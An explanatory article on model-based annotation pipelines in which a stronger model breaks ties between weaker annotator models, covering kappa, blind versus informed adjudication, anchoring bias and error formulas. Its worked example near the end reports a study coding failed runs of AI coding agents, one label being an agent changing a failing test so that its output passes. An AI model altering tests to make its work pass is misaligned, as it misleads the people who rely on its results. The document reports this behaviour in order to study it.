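# Using a stronger language model to settle disagreements between weaker annotators

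## What does it mean for a stronger model to break ties between annotators?

Breaking ties with a stronger model is a method of labelling data. Two or more cheap language models each label every item, and a more capable model sets the final label where they disagree. Researchers use the method to grade AI systems' answers, sort documents into categories and mark up text for training or analysis. An annotator is a person or model that assigns a label. The stronger model is the adjudicator, also called the "tie-breaker" or "arbitrator".

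In *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, March 2025), language models graded other models' answers to factual questions. One question asked which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. GPT-3.5 answered Hermann Müller, which matched the reference answer, and the human graders accepted it. Mistral 7B, a small open model, marked it False on the grounds that Müller was the chancellor and Gustav Stresemann had signed. (Müller did become chancellor, but a year after the signing.) Suppose that the second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, marks the same answer True. Because the two graders disagree, the item goes to a third model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which in this case would be grading its own answer. The third model is given the question, the answer and the reference, and returns True, so True becomes the final label by two verdicts to one. If Llama had also returned False, the item would have counted as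 agreed and would not have gone to the third model, so the wrong label would have been final.

A model that grades another model's output is a judge model, and its verdict is a label like any other. The adjudication in the example is blind because the third model doesn't see the first two verdicts. In informed adjudication, it sees the competing labels and sometimes the annotators' reasons. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, July 2026) used informed adjudication. Three models labelled 31,505 conference papers, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided the 8,583 on which they reached no consensus, using the paper and all three sets of labels.

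### Why label with models at all?

Human annotation is slow and expensive. Fang and colleagues wanted to label 31,505 papers by the mental abilities each one studied, choosing from 14 domains and 91 subskills, and few research groups could pay experts to read that many. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) still calls human annotation the gold standard for opinion labelling, but uses models because human annotation does not scale.

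On some tasks, models already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (June 2025), a large collection of categorised web pages, six people labelled 1,150 documents, and each agreed more with two strong models than with the other people. This may be partly because a labeller who makes few random mistakes will match each of several careless labellers better than they match each other. *Auto-Features* (November 2026), a collection of text about car equipment, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.682 between model and human and 0.641 between two humans. The human-human figure comes from only 108 tasks and the model-human figure from 1,301, so the project claims only that the model is as reliable as one additional human annotator. Such results may not hold on a new task. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (July 2026), a study of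 evaluative language, advises checking on every new task whether a model really outperforms trained non-experts.

Any such check needs human reference labels, which are labels assigned by people and used as the standard for comparison. These labels can also contain errors.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

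$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Take two graders and 100 answers. Both graders mark 45 answers correct, both mark another 45 incorrect, and they split on the last ten, five in each direction. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each grader used "correct" half the time, so by chance they would both write "correct" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the answers and both write "incorrect" on another 0.25. That makes $p_e$ = 0.50, and

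$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

Now suppose nearly all the answers are good. The graders agree that 89 are correct and one is incorrect, and they again disagree on ten, with each grader marking five of those correct. Raw agreement is still 0.90. But each grader now marks 94 of the 100 answers correct, so the expected agreement by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa falls to 0.11.

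This drop, the "kappa paradox", carries information even though it can look like a fault in the formula. The two graders marked eleven answers incorrect between them but agreed on only one. That much disagreement is acceptable for estimating the overall pass rate, but not for finding the incorrect answers.

The same thing happens with real graders. Badshah and Sajjad had three people mark DeepSeek-V3's answers to two sets of questions, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two labellers. On the first set, where the human majority marked about 60% of answers correct, the graders agreed on 92.0% of answers and kappa was 0.889. On the second, where the majority marked about 94% correct, they agreed on 90.0% and kappa was 0.456. Hovy (2007), in *Toward a ‘Science’ of Annotation*, a talk on building labelled collections of text,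 asked whether such a low kappa matters, and left the answer dependent on what the labels are for.

Rare labels deserve attention in tie-breaking because they tend to turn up among the contested items. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (November 2026) had three models judge whether company reports complied with international accounting rules. "Complied" made up 4.4% of the full set, and its share was 2.3 times as high among the items the models disagreed on.

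### The human practice behind it

Long before language models, annotation projects had two people label the same items independently and a senior person settle their disagreements. Papers usually cite a 2010 article by Eduard Hovy and Julia Lavid on annotation as a science for this practice, and Negi and colleagues name the article as their inspiration. In a 2007 talk, Hovy described the procedure for OntoNotes, a project where annotators chose the right dictionary sense for each use of a word.

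At least two annotators first labeled 50 sentences containing the word. If they agreed on 90% or more, they went on to the remaining sentences. Otherwise, the adjudicator and a manager looked for the reason and sent the word back to the person who had written the sense definitions. After the full round, the adjudicator settled the remaining disagreements, and the project counted how often the adjudicator sided with each annotator. On the noun "amount", the adjudicator settled 78 cases, agreeing with one annotator 91% of the time and with the other 9%. The project attributed this to a bad annotator. On "payment", the 73 decisions split almost evenly, 49% to 51%. The project treated an even split as a sign of bad definitions, so it sent the word back for new ones.

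The human adjudicator had two jobs, to settle the item and to find out why the annotators disagreed. *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) goes further and treats disagreement as a sign that the task was badly designed or described, unless the researchers set out to collect different viewpoints. A pipeline that passes each contested item to a model and stores the answer does only the first job, unless someone also tallies the decisions. Human adjudication is still used, for example in *SafeTutors* (March 2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, where two annotators first discussed their disagreements and a senior researcher gave the final label if they still disagreed.

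### How it differs from voting, single judges, debate and confidence rules

In a majority vote, every annotator labels every item and the most common label wins. *SynthAVE* (July 2026), which labels product attributes for online shops, uses 21 judges and three possible labels. Exact ties, such as 9–9–3, occur in well under 1% of samples. With only two annotators, every disagreement is a tie, so a tie-breaker is needed each time they disagree.

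When labels are True/False and the adjudicator doesn't see the annotators' labels, tie-breaking gives the same result as a three-way vote among the same models, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. But tie-breaking calls the third model only when the first two disagree. The results can differ if the adjudicator sees the other labels, or if there are more than two possible labels and all three models choose differently. In that second case a vote has no winner, while an adjudicator with the final say still produces a label. Voting is also harder when labels are open-ended. Negi and colleagues ask models to copy out the words that express an opinion and the words for its target. Given a reviewer who "had hoped for better battery life", one annotator might copy "hoped for better" and another just "better". An exact count treats these as different labels, though a reader would call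 them nearly the same, so Negi and colleagues had to write matching rules before they could hold a vote.

A single judge model labels every item alone. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, mainly uses Llama 3.3 70B this way. An expert labelled 320 of the responses as a check, and a second expert labelled 100 of those. Where the two experts agreed, the judge matched them on 84–96% of cases for most of the questions asked, but on only 44.9% for one question with four possible answers. With only one judge, there were no disagreements between annotators that could have pointed to this problem, so it took the human labels to reveal it.

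Annotators in a tie-breaking pipeline never answer each other, whereas models in a debate read each other's arguments and reply, often over several rounds, as in the 2024 system ChatEval. Some research on debate also reverses the roles, with weak models judging arguments between strong ones. Kenton and colleagues studied this setup in 2024 to learn how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

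Tie-breaking is one form of escalation, which means sending an item to a more expensive model or to a person when a trigger condition is met. Here the trigger is disagreement, and the common alternative is low confidence. *ARC* (August 2026), which labels the conversational strategy behind a chatbot's reply, uses both triggers. Two models each give a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the labels match, the pipeline accepts the label when the confidence is above 0.85. If they differ and one model is more confident by over 0.15, the pipeline uses that model's label. Three people label the unclear cases. A confidence rule can catch items on which both models agree with low confidence, which a disagreement rule misses. But it relies on the scores, and a model can be confidently wrong, as Mistral 7B was about Stresemann.

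### What "stronger" means

A stronger model may be one that scores higher on general benchmarks, has more parameters, costs more per call, or makes fewer mistakes on the task at hand. Only the last is directly relevant to a contested item, and the other three don't reliably predict how accurate a model will be on the task.

Negi and colleagues tested three models in each size class on held-out examples of the task and made the highest scorer the adjudicator. Among the mid-sized models, this was Qwen3-14B, which scored higher than the larger gpt-oss-20b. They acknowledge the drawback that the adjudicator is also one of the three annotators, so it settles disagreements that involve its own labels. *SynthAVE* also uses task performance, settling its rare ties in favour of the judge with the best record on an audited subset.

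A model with a stronger reputation can be a worse judge. Badshah and Sajjad describe their arbitrator as the more powerful model, and in the main experiment it was GPT-3.5-turbo. (The peer-reviewed version, *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, December 2025), calls it only a "third judge".) Yet when they compared the models with human graders, Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two first judges, scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo in 13 of 16 combinations of answering model and question set, and equalled it in one. Even Mistral 7B scored higher when grading one model's answers to ambiguous questions, by 0.944 to 0.891 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same kind of gap. For *Peerify* (September 2026), a test of whether claims in peer reviews hold up, GPT-5-mini and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 800 claims. A person decided the contested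 ones, siding with GPT-5-mini about 49% of the time and with Claude about 41%.

Some researchers want a typical judge more than a strong one. *Silent Arbitration* (November 2026), on how models handle conflicting instructions, compared five judges on 120 responses and picked DeepSeek-v3.2 because it was the most typical of the panel, matching the majority of the other judges on 84% of items. This is a sensible way to avoid an eccentric judge, but if the panel shares a mistake, the method favours a judge that makes the same mistake.

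### Three questions that decide whether it works

Are the agreed items right? Is the adjudicator right on the contested ones? And how would anyone know?

Most labels in such a pipeline never reach the adjudicator. In Fang and colleagues' collection, consensus settled the labels for 22,922 papers (73%) without Claude Opus 4.8. The quality of those labels depends on the weaker models alone, and agreement is weak evidence of quality because annotators that make the same mistakes will often agree. Rebecca Passonneau and Bob Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), argued from a case study of word senses that the standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality collection.

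On contested items, the adjudicator has to be right more often than the better of the two annotators. Otherwise the pipeline could keep that annotator's label and save the money. In *Peerify*, the adjudicator would have to be right on more than about 49% of these items. They are the hard cases, and a model's accuracy over a whole dataset is weak evidence of its accuracy on them. In roughly one in ten of the *Peerify* disputes, both labels were wrong and the person supplied a third, so an adjudicator that could only pick between the two would have failed on those.

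Checking whether the adjudicator is accurate enough requires human labels, but people are least sure of themselves on the items where models disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (September 2026) found that models disagree with one another far more on texts that also divide human coders. In the accounting study, three analysts each labelled 161 items on which the models had split, including all the worst splits. The analysts were unanimous on 81, and their kappa was 0.39. Fang and colleagues had two experts review 50 papers drawn from the whole pool, and report a kappa of 0.70 between the two experts. This kappa does not measure how often either expert agreed with the pipeline, or with Claude Opus 4.8 on the papers it decided.

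## How is such a pipeline built?

Anyone who builds a tie-breaking pipeline has to choose the annotators, define a disagreement, decide what the adjudicator sees and what it may answer, and settle what happens to its answer. The steps themselves hardly vary. In this pseudocode, the numbers mark the five choices:

```
for each item:
    labels = one label from each annotator          # 1 which annotators
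    if labels match:                                # 2 what counts as a match
        final = the shared label
    else:
        file = item + source material + instructions
        if adjudication is informed:                # 3 what the adjudicator sees
            add the labels (and reasons) to file,
                names hidden, order shuffled
        answer = adjudicator(file)                  # 4 what it may answer
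        final = settle(answer, labels)              # 5 final, one vote, or a person
    save labels, answer, final and how the item was settled
```

The last line takes almost no effort to include, and it lets a project count later how often the adjudicator sided with each annotator. OntoNotes found its bad annotator this way.

### Which annotators, and how many?

Using two annotators is cheapest. Adding a third sends more items to the adjudicator but lets fewer errors go unreviewed. Suppose the labels are yes/no and each annotator is wrong on 10% of items, independently of the others. Two annotators then disagree on 18% of items and agree on the wrong label on 1%. With three annotators, if every item without a unanimous label goes to the adjudicator, it reviews 27% of items, and the annotators all agree on the wrong label on only 0.1%.

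Real models' mistakes aren't independent, so the gain is smaller than this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026) estimates that a panel of nine judge models was worth about two independent ones. Models with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes, which is a reason to pick annotators from different developers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) used one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

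The pipeline can also call the third annotator only when the first two disagree. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation* to categorize code snippets with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It saves model calls but loses information. The plan for *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026) was to have two human annotators and a third to arbitrate, but all three ended up labelling every item so that systematic disagreements could be distinguished from noisy ones. If one annotator always departs from the other two in the same direction, the instructions probably allow two readings. This pattern is harder to see when the third annotator labels only the contested items.

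The adjudicator needs to be tested separately, because a model that labels well may not settle disputes well. Negi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B as an annotator on one set of restaurant reviews, and it scored 63.4 on a scale where 100 means finding every opinion and adding no false ones. When the same model adjudicated between three annotators, the score fell to 61.7. The researchers then kept the annotators' labels but replaced the adjudicator with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller model that reasons at length before it answers, and the score rose to 66.5.

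### What counts as a disagreement?

Any difference between yes/no labels is a disagreement, but other kinds of label need a rule for what counts as one. That rule largely determines how many items go to the adjudicator.

When annotators give ordered scores, what counts as a disagreement depends on how the scores will be used. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (August 2026) had models score texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. On such a scale, 3.9 and 4.1 are almost the same but lead to opposite decisions, while 1.0 and 3.0 are far apart and both fail. A project that only needs pass or fail should compare the decisions. One that will publish the scores could instead ignore gaps below some size, such as one point.

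A pipeline that counted labels one step apart as agreement between its annotators would save many adjudications, but it would need a rule for which of the two labels to keep. In *Peerify*, where the labels run from Supported through Partially Supported to Not Supported, people checked 300 of the pipeline's labels by hand. The people and the pipeline gave exactly the same label to 90.3% of the claims, and the figure rises to 97.0% if labels one step apart also count as a match. So 20 of the 29 mismatches were only one step apart.

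When an item can have several labels, the pipeline can compare the annotators' whole sets of labels or compare each label separately. Suppose one annotator marks a customer complaint "late" and "damaged", and two others mark it only "late". Comparing whole sets treats the complaint as disputed, while comparing each label shows that the annotators all agree on "late" and disagree only on "damaged", with two of the three against it. Whole-set comparison sends more items to the adjudicator, and the number grows with the length of the label list because annotators can disagree on each added label.

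Negi and colleagues wrote three rules for matching text spans. The strict one requires identical text. A looser one treats two opinions as the same if they have the same sentiment and share words in both the target and the opinion. The third matches two answers if at least half of their fields agree and some of the quoted text overlaps, and the vote then settles each field separately. These rules were written for voting, but they can also decide what goes to an adjudicator. The strict one would send the adjudicator many harmless differences in wording. A loose one could treat "good" and "not good" as agreement because they share a word, unless their sentiment labels differed.

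With three or more annotators, somebody also has to decide what a split vote means. Yuan and colleagues sorted outcomes into full agreement, partial agreement (two against one) and no agreement. A person decided the cases with no agreement, and those with partial agreement if the models' confidence was below 0.8. The share of items that needed a person depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Items sent to a person |
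|---|---|
| Is this snippet JavaScript? | 0% |
| Is it web development? | 6.7% |
| Which of five kinds of web code is it? | 33.3% |
| It fits none of the five: name a new category | 67.2% |

The models in that study are long out of date, and current ones would probably disagree less. But the pattern should still hold, because a longer or open-ended list of labels leaves more room to disagree.

Exact ties become rarer as the panel grows. On a task with three possible labels, the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tied on 11 of 1,000 items, four of them 3–3–3 and seven 4–4–1. The rule for breaking ties is still worth documenting, because the software will apply one either way. The same researchers looked at ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, and found 28 items whose top two labels were tied. The published answer for each was the label the program had counted first, an undocumented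 side effect. This did little harm here, since reversing all 28 answers changed the panel's measured accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### What does the adjudicator see?

The first step, before any decision about labels, is to give the adjudicator the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) tested judge models at three levels of capability, with and without the source document. Without it, they scored between 0.565 and 0.587 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and the strongest model was barely better than the weakest. With the document, the lowest score was 0.775. (The paper calls the judges without the document "blind", a term this report uses differently.) Paying for a stronger adjudicator may be a waste of money if it sees only a short excerpt.

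In *Peerify*, two models disagreed more often about objective claims, such as whether a paper compares its method with a particular rival, than about matters of opinion (41.4% versus 38.2%). The researchers attribute this to the models finding different passages in a long manuscript, since an objective claim can depend on a single fact somewhere in the text. An adjudicator can settle that kind of dispute only if it has both passages.

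The next choice is whether the adjudicator sees the annotators' answers. A blind adjudicator doesn't, so its opinion is independent and easy to interpret. If it agrees with an annotator, two models have reached the same label separately. But when the labels are sets or spans, a blind adjudicator's answer often matches none of the annotators' and adds another competing answer. An informed adjudicator can compare the annotators' answers directly, and their reasons may point it to a passage it would have missed, but it may also defer to those answers or reasons.

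Kapetanovic and colleagues measured how strong that pull can be. They used 441 business messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge these again. It corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers then attached a random wrong label to each of the 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without seeing a label, but it switched to the attached wrong label on 17 of them. When the prompt included an instruction to disregard the earlier result, 7 of 163 correct answers switched. On a separate task with numerical scores, a similar warning did not reduce the overall shift.

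These numbers probably overstate the danger for a tie-breaker. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it saw a single earlier label that was always wrong, whereas real annotators are often right. An adjudicator also sees at least two conflicting labels, so it has reason to question them. The risk is probably greatest when the evidence looks lopsided, such as when two annotators disagree with one, or when one explanation is long and confident and the other is short.

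Projects that use people to settle disagreements also hide labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (September 2026), experts labelled remarks on which several models disagreed. They did not see the label that had led to each remark's selection, and the stated reason was to avoid bias. A pipeline can also ask a model to label each case twice, first without the annotators' labels and then with them, saving the first answer before showing the labels. This doubles the number of calls to the adjudicator, but it records every case in which seeing the labels changed the model's answer.

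If the adjudicator does see the labels, it should not see who gave them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026) had judge models compare pairs of summaries tagged as written by either a language model or traditional machine learning. With an ordinary prompt, the judges strongly preferred the summary with the language-model tag, even when a language model had written both. Hiding the names also helps stop the adjudicator from favouring models from its own family, although a distinctive style of reasoning may still reveal an annotator's identity. Shuffling the answers counters the tendency to prefer whichever comes first, and saving the order, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did, lets the project measure that tendency afterwards.

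### What may it answer?

The simplest instruction is to pick one of the candidates. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (October 2026) uses a prompt close to this. The final judge receives three labels with their reasoning, and a similar item with a known correct answer, and must check the logic and select the best result. A separate instruction covers cases where all three labels differ.

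Choosing between the candidate labels works only if one of them is right, and in *Peerify* sometimes neither was. Its two models labelled all 800 claims twice, once from the authors' replies to the reviewers and once from the manuscripts. Each claim could be Supported, Partially Supported, Not Supported or Not Determined. For every disagreement, a person saw the claim, the source material and both labels, with the models' names hidden and the order randomised. The person could choose either or assign a new one.

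| Labelled from | Contested claims | GPT-5-mini right | Claude Sonnet 4.6 right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' replies | 320 (40.0% of 800) | 158 | 136 | 26 (8.1%) |
| Manuscripts | 341 (42.6% of 800) | 168 | 137 | 35 (10.3%) |

The verdicts in the second row add up to 340, so the published figures leave one claim unaccounted for. Neither model was right on 3% to 4% of the whole collection. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a person looking at two suggestions can be tempted to accept the closer one when both are wrong. Yes/no labels don't have this problem, since two annotators who disagree have covered both possible answers.

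The more complex the answer, the more often the adjudicator needs to give a label that no annotator proposed. On the harder of their two tasks, Negi and colleagues asked for each opinion's target, the target's category, the opinion words and the sentiment. With the mid-sized open models, 53% of the adjudicator's answers copied an annotator's, 14% combined parts from different annotators, and 33% contained something that no annotator had proposed. For example, one review called a computer great for showing videos. The three annotators filed this remark under the wrong categories, including the laptop in general and the processor. The adjudicator filed it under the laptop's operational performance, as the human annotators had.

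The adjudicator's choice of answers needs limits. The task's guidelines allow only targets that appear in the text, but one annotator gave "delivery" as a target for the sentence "It arrived so fast and customer service was great", and the adjudicator kept it. A few lines of code that checked whether the target appeared in the sentence could have rejected that answer. Free-text labels can also be inconsistent and too narrow. When Yuan and colleagues let their models name new categories, the models labeled similar snippets "hardware description" in one case and "HDL programming" in another, and 73% of the new categories held fewer than three items. It is safer to let the adjudicator choose any label on the project's list, or "other" with an explanation that a person reads.

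The last option is to let the stronger model decline to pick a winner. When it has to choose between near-equals, its answer is more likely to be arbitrary. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues gave judge models 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good, and showed each pair in both orders (*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, December 2025). When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick a winner, its choices favoured the first position by a margin of 14.5%. When it could also answer "tie", the margin among its remaining choices fell to 3.1%.

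But how often a model declines depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With three slightly different prompts, the same model called a tie in 12.4% to 37.6% of cases. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, judges with the ordinary prompt never called a tie between the tagged summaries, while a more careful prompt produced many ties. So a project can't treat the number of undecided items as a property of its data, and it should test the wording on a small sample before promising a certain amount of human review.

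"Cannot decide" also has to stay separate from any label for missing evidence. In *Peerify*, Not Determined means that the source doesn't settle the claim, and an adjudicator can be quite sure that this label is correct. If the same label also covers the adjudicator's own doubts, nobody can tell which items still need human review.

### Is its label final?

Making the adjudicator's label final is the cheapest option and the easiest to describe, but any mistake the adjudicator makes on a contested item then enters the data uncorrected.

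Counting the stronger model's label as one vote among several can produce odd results, even though it looks more cautious. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (May 2026), a study of how well models detect made-up content, two people reviewed items with the original label and two models' reasons in front of them. They judged separately and then discussed any differences. If they still disagreed, the majority of five labels decided: the original, the two models' and their own two. If the only question is whether a text contains made-up content, two people who disagree cancel each other out, and the three labels they were supposed to review decide the outcome. Having a third person review these items would have avoided this problem.

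Passing the item on to a person costs the most, and projects usually keep it for cases where the adjudicator declines to decide, matches none of the annotators, or reports low confidence. The order can also be reversed, with a person labelling first and a model checking. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), a member of the research team labelled 183 items without seeing the existing labels, and a language model then made a second pass. The person's label stood unless the model disagreed, in which case another person set the final label. The 183 items included some on which both of the judge models under study had matched the original labels, so the check was not limited to items where a judge model had disagreed with them.

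An adjudicator's decisions can also improve the instructions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, the experts had to write a reason for each label, and a language model used the labels and reasons to rewrite the definitions. This restores part of what human adjudicators used to do, which was to find out why the annotators disagreed.

### A complete example from November 2026

Hamdi and colleagues asked AI coding agents to write finite element programs, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. In 249 runs, the agent finished and submitted code that failed the researchers' tests. The team wanted to know what was wrong with the agents' own checking.

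Their codebook, the document that defines the labels, lists six weaknesses. An agent might test too few situations, or rely on checks too general to prove the numbers right. It might allow errors large enough for a wrong answer to pass, or compare its code with a calculation that contains the same mistake. It might change a failing test to fit the output, or change the code after the last test. The codebook also has an "other" label and a label for runs with no checking at all. A run can have several weaknesses, so each judgement is a set of labels.

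GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judged every run separately. Each saw the task, the full log of the agent's work, the submitted code, a correct version and the test results, and returned its labels with a short reason for each and a flag for uncertainty. The pipeline accepted the labels if all three sets were identical, and otherwise sent the run to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra received the same material plus the three judges' labels, reasons and flags, but not the names of the judges or the coding model. It could keep, remove or add labels, including ones that no judge had proposed. It was instructed not to count votes or defer to any judge, and its answer was final.

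The three sets matched in 104 runs. The other 145, or 58%, went to GPT-6 Astra. That is a high rate for three strong models, and the whole-set rule explains much of it. The paper gives a kappa and a frequency for each weakness, and from these one can work out how many runs the judges split on:

| Weakness in the agent's checking | Runs on which the judges split | Share of the judges' verdicts | Share of final labels |
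|---|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 63 | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Checks too general | 56 | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| Comparison shares the mistake | 36 | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| Test changed to fit the output | 19 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Errors allowed too large | 10 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Code changed after the last test | 4 | 4.7% | 6.0% |

For each weakness, the judges disagreed on no more than about a quarter of the runs. They had 188 disagreements in total, an average of 1.3 per contested run, so most of the runs that went to GPT-6 Astra probably had only one disputed label.

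The team could have settled all 249 runs without an adjudicator by taking a majority vote on each label, since each weakness is a yes/no question and three judges can't tie. But an adjudicator can keep a weakness that only one judge noticed. GPT-6 Astra seems to have kept many of these, because every weakness in the table is more common in the final labels than in the judges' verdicts. The average judge found 1.75 weaknesses per run, and the final labels contain 1.94. The agreed runs kept their labels, so the whole increase comes from the contested ones, at about one extra label for every three runs that GPT-6 Astra decided. It also added at least one label that no judge had given. According to the published figures, at most 14 runs had any judge reporting that the agent changed its code after the last test, but 15 runs have that label in the final set.

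GPT-6 Astra may have caught weaknesses that the judges missed, or it may have found fault too readily. Human labels for some of the 145 runs would show which, but Hamdi and colleagues report no human check of the final labels. They acknowledge that the judging and adjudication may have misclassified some runs. Earlier in the process, people read more than 20 failed runs to draft the codebook, looked into disagreements between two trial judges, and reviewed the cases marked "other".

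They also used agreement between the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, to decide when the codebook was finished. *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026) gives a reason for caution. After Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the scoring instructions for three existing collections without seeing any human labels, five judge models agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not improve.

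## Which errors can a tie-breaker fix, and which can it never see?

A tie-breaker can correct a wrong label only if the annotators disagree about it. If they all make the same mistake, it stays in the data, however capable the tie-breaker is. The quality of the final labels therefore depends heavily on how often the annotators make the same mistakes.

### The error formula

Every item falls into one of three groups: the annotators agree and are right, they agree and are wrong, or they disagree. Let $c$ be the share of all items on which they agree on a wrong label, $d$ the share they contest, and $q$ the adjudicator's accuracy on the contested items. The final labels are wrong on the whole of $c$ and on the part of $d$ that the adjudicator decides wrongly:

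$$\text{final error} = c + d(1 - q)$$

For yes/no labels, $d$ follows from the annotators' error rates. Suppose the first annotator is wrong on a share $a$ of the items and the second on a share $b$. Both rates include the shared errors, so the first is wrong alone on $a - c$ and the second is wrong alone on $b - c$. Those are exactly the contested items:

$$d = a + b - 2c$$

Suppose two annotators are each wrong on 15% of items, and an adjudicator is right on 80% of the items they disagree on. If the annotators' errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of items.

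The two annotators' errors may be correlated. If each annotator has a column with 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, $r$ is the correlation between the two columns. At $r$ = 0, the errors coincide only as often as expected by chance, and at $r$ = 1, both annotators fail on exactly the same items. When both have the same error rate $a$, the share of items they both get wrong is $c = a^2 + r\,a(1 - a)$. With $a$ = 0.15 and $r$ = 0.5, $c$ is 0.0225 + 0.5 × 0.1275, or about 8.6%.

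| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and wrong | 2.25% | 8.6% |
| Contested | 25.5% | 12.75% |
| Contested and decided wrongly | 5.1% | 2.55% |
| Final error | 7.35% | 11.2% |

The disagreement rate alone is a misleading way to compare the two pipelines. The second has half as many disputes and needs half as many calls to the adjudicator, but its labels contain about one and a half times as many errors. Each annotator is wrong on 15% of items in both pipelines. The adjudicator receives 85% of those mistakes when the annotators' errors are independent, but only 42.5% when they are correlated, as in the second pipeline.

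Even a perfect adjudicator would leave a final error of 2.25% in the first case and 8.6% in the second, so improving the adjudicator can't remove the difference between them. The example keeps $q$ at 0.80 in both cases, but in a real pipeline $q$ could change with the mix of contested items.

With more than two possible labels, the formula for the final error stays the same, but $c$ now depends on how often both annotators are wrong and how often they then choose the same wrong label. If they choose different wrong labels, the item is contested and the adjudicator can still label it correctly. Suppose again that both annotators are wrong on 8.6% of items, but that they choose the same wrong label in only 60% of those cases. Then $c$ is 5.2% and $d$ is 16.2%. If the adjudicator is still right on 80% of contested items despite the longer list of labels, the final error falls from 11.2% to 8.4%.

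### Why a blind tie-breaker is a majority vote

With yes/no labels, a blind tie-breaker gives the same labels as a three-way vote, as the formula shows. The vote is wrong when both annotators are wrong, which happens at rate $c$, or when exactly one is wrong and the adjudicator agrees with that annotator, which happens at rate $d(1 - q)$.

What is known about voting, including how it can fail, also applies to tie-breaking. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (September 2025) explains that voting works by letting errors cancel out. When errors are correlated, the majority vote can be wrong more often than the average voter, but never more than twice as often.

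In a small example, two annotators and an adjudicator each label the same 100 items and get 20 wrong. The two annotators give the same wrong label on ten items, the first annotator and the adjudicator on another ten, and the second annotator and the adjudicator on ten more. The majority is then wrong on 30 items, more than any single model. The adjudicator is right on 80% of all items but on none of the 20 where the annotators disagree, so an adjudicator's overall accuracy can't be used in place of $q$.

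With more than two possible labels, the equivalence fails only when all three models choose different ones. Adding a third annotator also breaks it if the pipeline sends every item without a unanimous label to the adjudicator, because the adjudicator can then overrule two annotators who agree, which a single vote could not do. This can make the final labels less accurate. If three annotators are each wrong on 15% of yes/no items, independently of one another, all three are wrong on only 0.34%, but 38.25% of items are contested. An adjudicator who is right on 80% of the contested items leaves a final error of 8.0%, compared with 7.35% for two annotators. A majority vote of the three annotators, without an adjudicator, would have an error of 6.1%.

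The extra items are those on which the first two annotators agree and the third disagrees. The first two are right on 85% of them and the adjudicator on only 80%, so sending these items to the adjudicator lowers accuracy.

### When does the pipeline beat the strong model alone?

A blind adjudicator gives a contested item the same label that it would have given if it had labelled the whole dataset. The pipeline and the strong model alone can therefore differ only on the agreed items. If $e_w$ is the annotators' error rate on those items and $e_s$ is the strong model's error rate on the same items, then

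$$\text{pipeline error} - \text{strong model's error} = (1 - d)(e_w - e_s)$$

The pipeline gives better labels only if the weak annotators' agreed labels are right more often than the strong model's labels for the same items.

Using the strong model only to settle disagreements can produce fewer errors than using it to label everything, even when it is more accurate overall than either annotator. This is because two independent annotators who agree have in effect checked each other. In the example with independent errors, the annotators agree on 74.5% of items and are wrong on 3.0% of those. If the strong model is wrong on 5% of the same items, labelling everything with it gives an error of 8.8%, compared with 7.35% for the pipeline. When the annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are wrong on 9.9% of the items they agree on. If the strong model is again wrong on 5% of the agreed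 items, labelling everything with it gives an error of 6.9%, compared with 11.2% for the pipeline.

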